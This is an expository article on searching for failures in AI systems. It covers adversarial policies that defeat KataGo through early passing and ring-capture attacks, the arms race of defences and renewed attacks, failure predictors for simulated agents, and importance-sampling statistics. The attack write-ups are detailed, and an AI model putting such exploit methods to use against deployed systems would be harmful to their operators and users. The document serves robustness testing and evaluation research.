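# Cheap simulation and repeatable queries in the search for AI failures

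## What a search for failures needs

Failure search is the part of AI testing in which people, or programs they write, look for at least one situation where an AI system fails. Engineers have long tested safety-critical software this way. The practice has become more important with neural networks, because a network can do very well on average and still fail badly on particular inputs. The success of a search depends on the searchers' ingenuity and also on the number of attempts they can make, which matters more than it may seem.

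The board game Go is close to ideal for this kind of search. A lost game takes only a little computing time, and the same two programs can play again immediately, from the empty board or from move 150. Using that freedom, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest Go program then publicly available and far stronger than any human. A car crash is at the other extreme. It costs money and may kill someone, and nobody can restore the street to its state two seconds before the impact to test whether steering differently would have helped.

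### Queries, rollouts, resets and verdicts

The system under test is the AI in which testers are looking for failures. A query is one input to that system together with the answer or action it returns, such as a board position and the move the system chooses. A rollout is a complete run in which the system's actions take effect, in the world or in a simulator, until there is an outcome. In Go, a rollout is a whole game and contains a query for every move the program makes. A reset returns the system and its surroundings to a chosen earlier state so that a run can start again from there. The verdict is the judgement of whether a rollout ended in failure.

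In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) treat the outcome of a test as a function of x, the starting conditions, which the testers choose, and Z, the randomness in the system and its surroundings, which they neither control nor observe. The function equals 1 for a catastrophic failure and 0 otherwise. Because of Z, the same starting conditions can lead to failure in one run and not in another. The failure rate, p, is the average of the function when starting conditions occur as often as they do in ordinary use. Researchers who test language-model agents use much the same scheme. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), an agent attempts each task several times, graders mark every attempt as a success or a failure, and the testers average first within tasks and then across them.

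### Six conditions that games meet together

In a game like Go, queries and rollouts take little compute, and testers can reset to any state. They can tell clearly whether the system has failed, and a failure harms nobody. They also have a fixed copy of the system that they can test without limit. Each of these six conditions can fail while others hold, so grouping them all as "cheap simulation" obscures which ones are met.

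Querying a network that drives a car takes a recorded camera image and a moment of computing, but finding out where the car would have ended up takes a car, a road and somebody behind the wheel. Uesato and colleagues designed their test method around this difference, because running and supervising an agent in the real world usually takes far more resources than evaluating a neural network. Queries can also be slow, however, because some robots run on policies (a policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a system chooses its next action) so large that computing the actions takes a long time. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, count this among the reasons why robotics laboratories manage only about 10 to 60 trials per setting.

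The other reason they give is the labour of resetting, since somebody has to spread the towel out again after every attempt at folding it. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) explains that some search algorithms need more than a fresh start, because they must be able to apply one disturbance for a single time step from a chosen state. This is possible in a simulator with saved states, but not with a real half-folded towel.

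Tests of software agents can take little compute and still be graded poorly. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of an automatic grader that looks for the word "Paris" in answers to a question about the capital of France. It marks "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" as correct every time, so repeating the test will never expose the mistake.

A crash leaves little doubt that the car failed, but testers cannot let one happen. *Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock, describes how a trained operator takes over when a self-driving car on a public road heads for trouble, and the developers later work out what the car would have done. When a failure would cause harm, testers may therefore have only a reconstruction of the outcome, whereas a Go player sees the actual result.

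The last condition, a fixed copy, may not hold even in Go. KataGo's developer kept adding positions from successful attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) then had to retrain its adversary, the program built to make KataGo lose, against later versions. This was possible because anyone can download a version of KataGo and keep it. A tester who reaches a system only through a company's web service gets whichever version the company is running that day, and only as many queries as the company permits.

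### Finding a failure, bounding a rate, comparing two systems

How much a missing condition hinders the search depends on the testers' aim. They may want to find one failure, show that the failure rate is below some bound, or show that one system fails less often than another. These aims require very different numbers of trials.

A search for failures needs only one counterexample to succeed. The searchers may pick the inputs, use anything they know about the system and stop at the first success, so no formula fixes the number of trials in advance, and clever methods can greatly reduce it. The result shows that a failure exists, but not how often it occurs. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary that beat KataGo in nearly every game but loses to human amateurs, and its win rate doesn't indicate how KataGo fares against ordinary opponents. Search methods also tend to converge on one failure,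 perhaps the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest unexplored, as *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), which studies language-model agents, scores methods for choosing test tasks separately on how well they estimate an agent's success rate and on how early they find its failures.

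Bounding the rate is a matter of counting. Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. It gets through one trial cleanly with probability 1 − p, and through n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want a run so long that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would have only a small chance of surviving it. If they want confidence C, that chance should be no more than 1 − C. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1 − C and taking logarithms gives the number of failure-free trials:

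n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

At 95% confidence the numerator is ln(0.05), or about −3. For small p the denominator is close to −p, so n ≈ 3/p. Doctors use the same approximation in reverse. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported no complications. After n operations without a complication, for n above 30, the true risk may still be as high as 3/n.

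For a failure rate of 0.1% (p = 0.001), the exact formula gives 2,995 trials and the approximation gives 3,000. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the number to about 4,600. These figures assume that no trial fails. If one does, the testers need about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim at 95% confidence. A system also needs a true failure rate well below the bound to have a fair chance of passing. With a true rate of 0.05%, half the permitted level, it would complete 3,000 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time.

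The formula rests on assumptions that a real test can easily break. The trials must resemble ordinary use. Littlewood and Strigini (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, define statistical testing as testing in which a random process produces the test cases with the probabilities they would have in actual use. Inputs picked by an adversary do not qualify, however many there are. The trials must also be independent. If the claim is that a robot hand can grasp unfamiliar objects, the relevant sample size is the number of objects, as *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out, so 3,000 grasps of the same ten objects are a small test. Finally, the grader must judge the trials correctly. If it misses half of all failures, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.2%.

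The value 3/n is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. A system with no failures in 30 trials has a limit of about 10%, and one with none in 300 has a limit of about 1%, but the two systems may be equally good. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* similarly criticizes the rule for being pessimistic by design and for leading to incoherent results when people use it to compare options.

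A proper comparison is usually the most expensive of the three jobs. Suppose that an existing system is known to fail in 0.1% of trials and that a new one really fails in 0.08%, an improvement of a fifth. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for this case. Write q for the new system's rate, and ask for 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is there:

n = q × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (p − q))²

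The testers need about 124,000 trials, roughly forty times as many as the failure-free bound required. If they have to measure both rates, they need more than twice that number for each system.

Comparisons need far fewer trials where failures are common, though still enough to strain a laboratory's budget. Snyder and colleagues could tell two towel-folding policies apart after about 20 real trials each, because one succeeded 56% of the time and the other 92%. Under a stricter standard of proof, distinguishing simulated policies with success rates of 40% and 56% took between 125 and 192 trials each, depending on the statistical method. A real-robot comparison of 68% with 76% was still undecided after 100 trials each. By comparison, the 10 to 20 real trials per condition that *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) gives as typical for work on robot hands looks small.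 *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robots, gives a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way for ten runs of a task when the success rate is near half. With a hundred runs, the margin falls to about 10 points.

Resets also let testers put two systems in exactly the same situations and look only at the cases in which one failed and the other did not, which removes much of the noise. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, 57 matched pairs are enough to separate two robot policies that differ by 20 points. The test plan in *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computer networks, replays the same faults under different conditions for this reason. Whole tests are also easier to repeat in software than in physical work such as surgery. When two models' scores on *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, differed by five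 tasks out of 555, the researchers ran two more rounds in fresh environments to check whether the order held.

### Why better systems are harder to test

Since n is roughly 3/p, a system that becomes ten times as reliable needs ten times as many random trials to demonstrate it. The same formula gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so finding a failure by random testing gets harder at the same rate. Uesato and colleagues tested a simulated humanoid whose only task was to stay on its feet, and it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A tester drawing starting poses at random would need more than 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more than the humanoid's entire training took. The researchers also compared 50 versions of the humanoid from different stages of training. Under random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the test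 could not rank those 36, although some were much less reliable than others.

A simulator can run this many trials. A robotics laboratory that stops at 60 trials cannot show a failure rate below about 5%, even if every trial succeeds. Human driving causes about one death per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock use the same arithmetic to calculate that self-driving cars would need hundreds of millions of test miles to show a rate that low.

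Failures are also harder to recognize in systems that outperform people, and running more trials does not solve this. An expert can often spot a mediocre program's error from its answer alone, so one query is enough to judge it. But when a superhuman Go program plays a move that looks wrong to a professional, the move may be a blunder, or it may be better than anything the professional would have found. The doubt lasts until the game is scored. Wang and colleagues observed that KataGo failed in ways quite unlike human mistakes, so human experience is probably also a weak guide to where such failures lie.

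Some superhuman answers can be checked without waiting for an outcome. A program can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, for example. But an expert who distrusts a treatment plan or a long-range forecast may be wrong, and only the outcome can show whether the answer was right. Testers of such a system need rollouts where queries would once have been enough. If the outcome is harmful or years away, they can ask the system a million questions for very little money and still not know which answers were failures.

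## Go: a million games against a fixed opponent

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling the last empty point next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

KataGo picks its moves with a neural network and a tree search. For any position, the network returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The search uses both to explore how the game might continue. Programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before it moves. At one visit there is no search, and KataGo plays about as well as a weak professional. Wang and colleagues estimate that it becomes superhuman at around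 128 visits. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and the mid-2022 version they attacked had trained on 56.6 million such games.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

At every stage of its training, the adversary played against a frozen KataGo network that did not change after a loss, so any weakness the adversary had begun to exploit was still there in the next game. Although the researchers had a copy of the network, they limited the adversary's access to it. The adversary could submit any position and see the network's output, but it could not use the weights, the internal numbers that determine that output. Testers who can run a program but cannot inspect its internal workings are in much the same situation.

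The adversary began as a small network with random weights that took about one-fiftieth as much compute to run as KataGo's. It played game after game and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it. This part of the method needed games that took little compute to simulate, clear results that a computer could determine by scoring the final board, and failures that harmed nobody. An untrained network loses almost every game to KataGo and learns little about winning from defeats alone. KataGo's training software also makes the network predict other things, such as who will end up owning each point, so it can learn something about Go even from lost games.

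Before each move, the adversary ran a tree search. Wang and colleagues had the search use KataGo's network to predict the reply whenever it reached KataGo's turn. A program that trains against itself can predict its opponent's replies with its own network, but an adversary that did so would be preparing for an opponent as weak as itself. The method required resets and queries that took little compute, since the search returned to the current position and tried another line up to 600 times per move. The replies came from KataGo's network alone, without the search that KataGo might run in the real game. A more faithful version reran KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's simulated turns, but that multiplied the compute by KataGo's number of visits, and the researchers used it only in some of their evaluations.

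The adversary also followed a curriculum. KataGo's developers publish the program's entire training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak version and move on once it was winning more than half its games. For the attack that eventually beat KataGo with search, the researchers started with a network as small as the adversary's own and worked up through eleven networks to the newest. They then raised the newest network's search in steps, mostly by doubling, from 1 visit to 131,072. The curriculum had 28 stages, and in the later ones the adversary had to win three-quarters of its games before moving on. This kind of curriculum needs a series of fixed copies, because an untrained adversary facing the finished program might never win a game to learn from. Uesato and colleagues also learned from weaker versions of their simulated systems.

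### Passing too early

After about 91,800 training games, the adversary had learned to beat KataGo by building a small secure area in one corner and scattering stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo's stones dominate. The scattered stones are hopeless by any human standard, and KataGo passes as though it had already won. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the rules used, an empty area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, so KataGo loses its large territory while the adversary keeps its corner. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and each time it had estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

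Two human players would agree that the stray stones were dead, remove them and award the game to KataGo. Some observers therefore suggested that KataGo had only been playing in a more human way. Wang and colleagues reply that they had turned off its options for human-style play and that it had trained under the rules by which it lost. The result was correct by those rules, although a Go player may still feel that it is little evidence of how well KataGo plays.

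The passing adversary stopped winning once KataGo searched with 32 visits or more. It also lost all 1,000 of its games against a version of KataGo with a hand-written patch that forbade passing until passing could no longer change the result.

### The ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo. The new adversary trained for 1.01 million games and learned a very different attack, which they call cyclic. The adversary first places a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds this group, linking its own stones into a closed ring. The adversary slowly surrounds the ring while KataGo plays elsewhere, then captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

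In one game that an expert on the team analysed, the doomed-looking group appeared at move 20 and the encirclement began at move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring until move 189, with moves that someone with a few months' experience might have found. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created the program, suspects that the network counts the same empty points several times as information travels round the ring, which makes the ring look much safer than it is.

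The researchers could study the mistake closely because they could return KataGo to the decisive position. They took ten positions in which it had made a losing move at 1,600 visits and let it search for longer. With 500,000 visits, it chose a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

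| KataGo's visits per move | Passing adversary's wins | Cyclic adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 99.9% of 1,048 games | 100% of 1,048 games |
| 8 | 15%, or 88% with the costlier search | – |
| 16 | 8% with the costlier search | – |
| 4,096 | – | 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched program, 97.3% of 1,000 against the ordinary one |
| 1 million | – | 82% of 50 games |
| 10 million | – | 72% of 50 games |

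At ten million visits, a single move can take more than an hour on good consumer hardware. Even in Go, rollouts become slow when the opponent searches for long enough, and the sample shrinks from a thousand games to fifty.

The comparison between the patched and ordinary programs matters because testers who modify a system may find faults in their own modification. In a side experiment, an adversary that started from an early KataGo network found such a fault. It learned to create positions in which the patched program could not pass and had to make a harmful move instead. It beat the patched program consistently but lost to the ordinary one. The cyclic adversary did slightly better against the ordinary program than against the patched one.

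### What the search cost

Training the passing adversary took 20.4 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, or 14%. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* later gave a higher figure for KataGo's training compute, which lowers the cyclic adversary's share to 10%. The passing adversary's training averaged about 19 seconds of GPU time per game. The average was a little over three minutes for the cyclic adversary, whose later opponents searched much more deeply.

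Most of the million games seem to have been necessary for this adversary. It could beat KataGo without search after 227 million of its 545 million training steps, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps. If the games were spread evenly over those steps, a team that stopped after 900,000 games might well have concluded that a moderate amount of search makes KataGo safe.

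The game count also leaves out the queries inside each game. Wang and colleagues give no total, but the published details allow a rough estimate. Six sample wins in *Adversarial policies in Go*, the team's online collection of game records, lasted 364 moves on average. Those games used the full-size board, however, and only 35% of the training games did. If the length of a game is proportional to the area of the board, an average training game had about 267 moves, and the adversary made about 134 of them. Roughly 300 of the 600 visits before each of those moves called KataGo's network. This gives:

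134 moves × 300 queries × 1.01 million games ≈ 40 billion queries

KataGo can reuse stored results for positions it has already evaluated, which might cut the number by up to half. But the estimate leaves out KataGo's own search before each real move, which reached 131,072 visits by the end of the curriculum. The true total is therefore probably at least tens of billions.

If every game took an hour of real time, the cyclic adversary's games would last about 115 years on one board, and the passing adversary's would last more than ten. An hour is only about 19 times the processor time that an average cyclic game used, so simulation's advantage comes at least as much from how easy it is to run copies side by side. With a hundred processors, the cyclic training would take about three weeks. With a hundred real boards, it would take 14 months and require a hundred sets of equipment and people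 to look after them. The simulation estimate also assumes that queries stay fast. If each of the 40 billion queries took a second and they ran one after another, they would take more than 1,200 years.

### Three defences and the attacks that beat them

In December 2022 Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training to repair the weakness, using resets to start about 0.08% of its self-play games in the middle of a cyclic attack. Over the following months the original adversary's win rate fell almost to zero. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against a May 2023 version of KataGo, and the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

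*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, by Tseng, McLean and colleagues, tested this defence and two others. The researchers attacked KataGo versions from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on the ring positions for much longer. They also ran a nine-round arms race, in each round training a defender against the latest adversary and then a new adversary against that defender. Finally, they trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that this might be why it misjudged large rings.

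New adversaries beat all three defences. The compute shares below include the training of any earlier adversary from which the new one started.

| Defended program | Adversary's compute as a share of the program's | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
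| Defender after nine rounds | 5% | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 |
| Defender after nine rounds | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The last share is high because the transformer was trained for only 563 GPU-days and because the attack built on the original cyclic adversary. The attack's additional training took 409 GPU-days.

All of these attacks used rings except the one that won 91% of its games against the December 2023 version. That adversary lures KataGo into giving up two stones in a situation where KataGo would need to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. Commenting on the article *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer noted that the low-compute attack on the nine-round defender and the attack on the transformer both still targeted ring-shaped groups. The defenders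 had evidently learned to handle particular rings without learning what makes rings dangerous, whereas an amateur can easily avoid all of these traps.

Defending against a known attack took little compute. When Wu added positions from both attacks on the December 2023 version to KataGo's training, the attacks' win rates fell from 65% to 3% and from 91% to zero. But it took only another 293 GPU-days to turn an older cyclic adversary into one that beat the May 2024 version. Over the nine rounds of the arms race, training adversaries to find the failures took 5,114 GPU-days, about 18 times the 282 GPU-days it took to train the defenders to avoid them.

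The arms race also shows that a failed search proves little. Tseng and colleagues trained two new adversaries against the final defender, and both did well at 512 visits but won only 4% and 5% of games at 4,096. The adversary from the last round of the arms race, however, won 42% of its games at 65,536 visits, so the two weaker results did not mean that the defender was nearly safe when it searched deeply. The researchers could not predict which training runs would succeed. One adversary that started from KataGo's own network, which already played superbly, made no progress in 50 million training steps.

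Later work has reduced the weakness but not removed it. *ResTNet* (2024) describes a network that alternates conventional layers with transformer layers. The network greatly lowered the cyclic adversary's average success rate from about 70%, but Tseng and colleagues note that it remained vulnerable to ring positions. KataGo has since added support for transformers, which play better with the same amount of computation. *ResTNet*'s results give little reason to expect that transformers alone will solve the problem. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a Go program that withstands an adversary freshly trained against it.

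### Was cheap play necessary?

Hobbyists and professionals had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited either weakness before them. Ordinary use is a poor way to find this kind of flaw, because good players rarely build such rings. Some programmers may have suspected that Go programs misjudged the rings, but nobody knew that an opponent could create them at will. The researchers themselves discovered the weakness only after their adversary had learned to use it.

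Playing many games was not enough to expose the flaw, however. KataGo had played 56 times as many games against itself as the cyclic adversary played against it, and it never learned to defend its rings. In self-play both sides have the same blind spot, so training rewards neither for steering the game towards it. The adversary found the flaw because it was rewarded only for beating one particular opponent, however badly it played otherwise.

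Researchers also found some failures with much less play. A member of the team built by hand a position in which Black can force a win with a simple strategy, and KataGo, playing both sides, lost it as Black 40% of the time. Such a position would hardly ever arise in a real game. A program that played random moves near the edge of the board won 45% of its games against KataGo's network without search when KataGo had Black. This attack stopped working once KataGo used four visits of search, and the researchers had thought of it only after watching their trained adversary. Other methods need no finished games, such as checking whether a chess engine gives consistent answers about related positions. The case for playing a million games is therefore strongest for the attack that beats KataGo in real play even when KataGo searches deeply.

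Once that attack was known, people could learn it from a few game records. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who worked on both research projects, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help against the strongest bot on a public Go server. The bot was a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically any opponent. Other players have since used ring attacks to defeat several leading programs. The later attacks varied in difficulty for Pelrine, who needed more than 20 attempts to copy one against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, but succeeded on the third attempt with another at 4,096 visits. The two-stone trick worked for Pelrine only when KataGo did not search.

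The trained adversary itself worked less well against other programs. Without further training, it won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%), both superhuman at the settings used. Its search modeled every opponent as KataGo, so it repeatedly mispredicted their moves. Pelrine, who could adapt to his opponent, beat Leela Zero even at 100,000 visits.

Even this weak transfer would help a tester who can play only a few games against the real target. At a success rate of 6.1%, 48 games give a 95% chance of at least one win, and at 3.5% about 84 games do. At an hour per game, that is two to four days of play instead of 115 years. The tester would first need to develop the attack against a similar program that can play many games quickly, and the two programs would have to share the flaw. The Go programs shared it, perhaps because they had all learned through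 similar self-play.

Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals, lost the first three games of his five-game match against AlphaGo in 2016 and won the fourth. His win doesn't necessarily show that a strong human can find an AI's blind spots without cheap simulation and repeated queries, because the 4–1 result suggests a gap at which the weaker player would win about one game in five anyway. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits is more than 600 points above the best human on the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating. With that gap, the human should win about 3% of games at most. Pelrine won 14 of 15, far more than the ratings predict, with a method that others could repeat. Lee couldn't test whether his idea would work again, because he had no frozen copy of AlphaGo to play against.

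## Simulated drivers and humanoids: how clever search saves trials

The adversary that beat KataGo started with random weights and learned about its victim only by playing against it. Four years earlier, Uesato and colleagues had instead started from a record of the failures that occurred while the system under test was still learning. This let them make their simulated humanoid fall after about 33 rollouts, compared with about 110,000 for random testing.

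The humanoid had 21 degrees of freedom, and a rollout failed if its head came within 70 centimetres of the ground. The testers chose its starting pose. In their other experiment, a neural network drove a car alone around a track in a racing simulator. The testers chose the shape of the track, and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. They tested five agents on each task. The typical driver hit a wall on about one random track in a thousand.

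### Learning from weaker versions

The method depends on a failure predictor, a small neural network that estimates the probability that the agent will fail from a given starting situation. Running the predictor takes far less computing than simulating what happens next. A predictor can learn from records of which starting situations led to failure, but the finished humanoid falls too rarely to provide enough examples. Even 300,000 rollouts would include only about three falls.

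Uesato and colleagues therefore used rollouts from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. They left out the beginning, when failures were very frequent, and kept the last 200,000 rollouts for the humanoid and the last 150,000 for the driver. They needed no new rollouts, because these had already been run to train the agents. The predictor also received the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions, so it could distinguish weaker early versions of the agent from the finished one.

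A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose the chance of a fall is the difficulty of the pose multiplied by the clumsiness of the agent. A version of the agent that falls a hundred times as often then provides a hundred times as many examples of difficult poses. The predictor's estimate of the finished agent's clumsiness may be far off, but that error changes every score by the same factor, so the poses stay in the same order, which is all the search needs.

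To choose a test, the researchers drew 10,000 poses at random, scored them all and ran the humanoid from the pose with the highest score. If it stayed up, they drew another 10,000. For the driver they drew 1,000 tracks at a time. Drawing fresh batches reduces the risk of getting stuck on a harmless start that an imperfect predictor scores high by mistake. If the predictor were perfect, the best strategy would be to find the single most dangerous start and test it repeatedly. Larger batches still helped, as the median number of rollouts before a fall dropped from 33 to 11 with 100,000 poses per batch and rose to 173 with 1,000.

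| Median of five agents | Driver | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts to a failure, random starts | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Rollouts to a failure, chosen starts | 5 | 33 |
| Reduction in rollouts | 198 times | 3,100 times |
| Time to a failure, random starts | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Time to a failure, chosen starts, including training the predictor | about 6 minutes | about 76 minutes |

The humanoid search reduced the number of rollouts much more than it reduced the total time, mainly because training the predictor took 70 minutes. The number of rollouts would matter more if each one needed a real robot and a supervisor.

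All the starting conditions came from the distribution that random testing uses, so these failures could occur in normal operation. The ring attack on KataGo, by contrast, relies on positions that ordinary opponents rarely create.

### Do old failures predict new ones?

The predictor is useful only if the finished agent's failures are related to its earlier ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this, and one of their results shows that the relationship can weaken. They also restarted the finished agent from every pose that had led to a failure in training. For the typical humanoid, this produced a fall within about 10,000 rollouts. But one of the five agents had learned to handle every recorded pose, though it still fell from others.

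*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how outdated such records become by rerunning most of the situations in three simulated agents' training logs with the finished agents. One agent parked a car, one kept a humanoid upright and one drove around a track.

| Agent | Situations rerun | Failed in training, passed when rerun | Passed in training, failed when rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
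| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| Driving | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

Going by the overall failure rates, roughly 30% of the finished parking agent's failures occurred in situations where an earlier version had passed, compared with about 57% for the humanoid and 44% for the driver. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since outcomes can vary between runs and the researchers reran each situation only once. Even so, a tester who treated the log as a list of the finished agent's weaknesses would be wrong about much of it.

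Predictors trained on such logs still find failures, because they can learn which kinds of situation are dangerous even when many entries are out of date. In *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, Biagiola and Tonella (2023) built on Uesato's predictor. Their program could take situations that had caused failures in training and alter them step by step to raise the predicted risk, rather than only drawing random batches. It found 50% more failures than Uesato's sampling on similar tasks.

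However, a search that starts from known failures can easily find them again, so Xu and colleagues counted only failures that were missing from the log. With the same kind of predictor and 50 tests, altering situations found an average of 4.8 new failures in the parking task, while sampling found 2.0. For the humanoid, the two methods found about the same number, 10.8 and 11.6.

*DreamTest* also changes the predictor. Uesato's network predicts the probability of failure directly from a start, whereas Xu and colleagues trained a model to simulate the whole rollout, including the agent's likely actions, and estimated the risk from several simulated runs. Averaging the predictions of ten such models found 14.5 new failures in 50 tests of the parking agent, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 for the driver. The best rival methods found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, although the difference for the humanoid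 could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one in the parking and driving tasks.

Removing the imagined rollouts made predictions much worse for driving but hardly changed them for the humanoid, probably because the humanoid's starting pose largely determines whether it falls. That may also help explain why Uesato's simpler predictor did so well with a humanoid.

These agents were much less reliable than Uesato's, failing in 1.4% to 12.8% of situations when rerun. The same check on Uesato's humanoid would require more than a million rollouts to collect even ten failures.

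Testers can also keep the predictor up to date by training it on rollouts of the current policy, as He, Tian and colleagues (2026) did in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*. One of their systems, a simulated four-legged robot, failed about once in 2,800 rollouts on randomly chosen terrain. In about 120,000 rollouts that favoured terrain with high predicted risk, the original policy failed at least 681 times, compared with about 43 expected on random terrain. Training on current rollouts avoids relying on old failures, but it needs new ones, which become rarer as the policy improves.

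### Turning chosen tests into a failure rate

A deliberately hard set of tests makes a system look worse than it is. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. Write P(x) for the probability of starting condition x in ordinary use and Q(x) for its probability in the test. If Cᵢ is 1 when test i ends in failure and 0 otherwise, the estimated failure rate after n tests is:

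(1/n) × Σ Cᵢ × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

If the testers choose a start fifty times as often as it occurs in ordinary use, a failure from that start counts for one-fiftieth. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many repetitions of the test, because the test probabilities cancel out. With f(x) for the chance of failure from x, the average value of one term is:

Σ Q(x) × f(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) × f(x)

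The right-hand side is the failure rate in ordinary use. The cancellation works for any Q that gives a nonzero chance of selection to every start from which the system can fail.

Suppose 1% of starts are hard and lead to failure one time in ten, while the rest never do. The true failure rate is then 0.1%. Testers run 1,000 rollouts, half of them from hard starts, and see about 50 failures, a raw rate of 5%. Each failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimate is 50 × 0.02 / 1,000, which gives the true rate of 0.1%. Random testing would need about 53,000 rollouts for the same precision, and 1,000 random rollouts would have a 37% chance of producing no failures.

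Suppose the testers were wrong about the easy starts, and one of them leads to a failure. Its weight is 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, as much as 99 failures from hard starts, so it triples the estimate to about 0.3%. If the tests miss such failures, the estimate will be too low, and the results won't show the error. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage. A common safeguard is to draw some of the tests from the ordinary distribution. If a fifth of the tests are drawn this way, no weight can exceed five. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses this safeguard, as does *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) for language models' wrong answers.

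Uesato and colleagues chose starts in proportion to their ordinary probability multiplied by the square root of the predicted risk. Of two equally common starts, one with four times the predicted risk was therefore chosen twice as often. They prove that this rule is the most efficient if the predictions are right. To get within a factor of three of the true failure rate in 95% of attempts, they needed 750 rollouts instead of 11,000 for the driver, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid.

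For the humanoid, the saving in estimating the failure rate is 34-fold, much smaller than the 3,100-fold saving in finding one fall, because the estimate has to cover every important kind of failure. As a precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random result if it contains several failures. At worst, this doubles the number of rollouts.

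The weighted estimates also helped choose between agents. Random testing had left 36 of the 50 versions of the humanoid tied with no falls. Using the weighted estimates led to a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would be expected to select. Reliability had not risen steadily during training, so taking the last version would have been a poor choice.

So far the testers have chosen only how each simulation starts. In many systems the danger comes from a series of small disturbances, such as gusts of wind or sensor errors, and the testers must choose one at every step. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* describes a method that bases each choice on the system's current state. It estimated failure rates more accurately than earlier methods on four simulated systems. *Scalable Importance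 Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) describes a method for finding a few combinations of disturbances that account for most failures, and includes a test on an aircraft's ground-collision avoidance system.

However, the weights of successive steps multiply, so a few rollouts may dominate the result. If each weight lies between a half and two, the product over thirty steps can be anything from about a billionth to about a billion. In one task, He and colleagues return to ordinary sampling whenever the running product drops below 0.01.

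### Restarting from near misses

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more frequent and corrects for the change afterwards. Multilevel splitting, which also dates from the 1950s, does not change their frequency and relies on resets. It needs a score that measures how close a rollout has come to failure.

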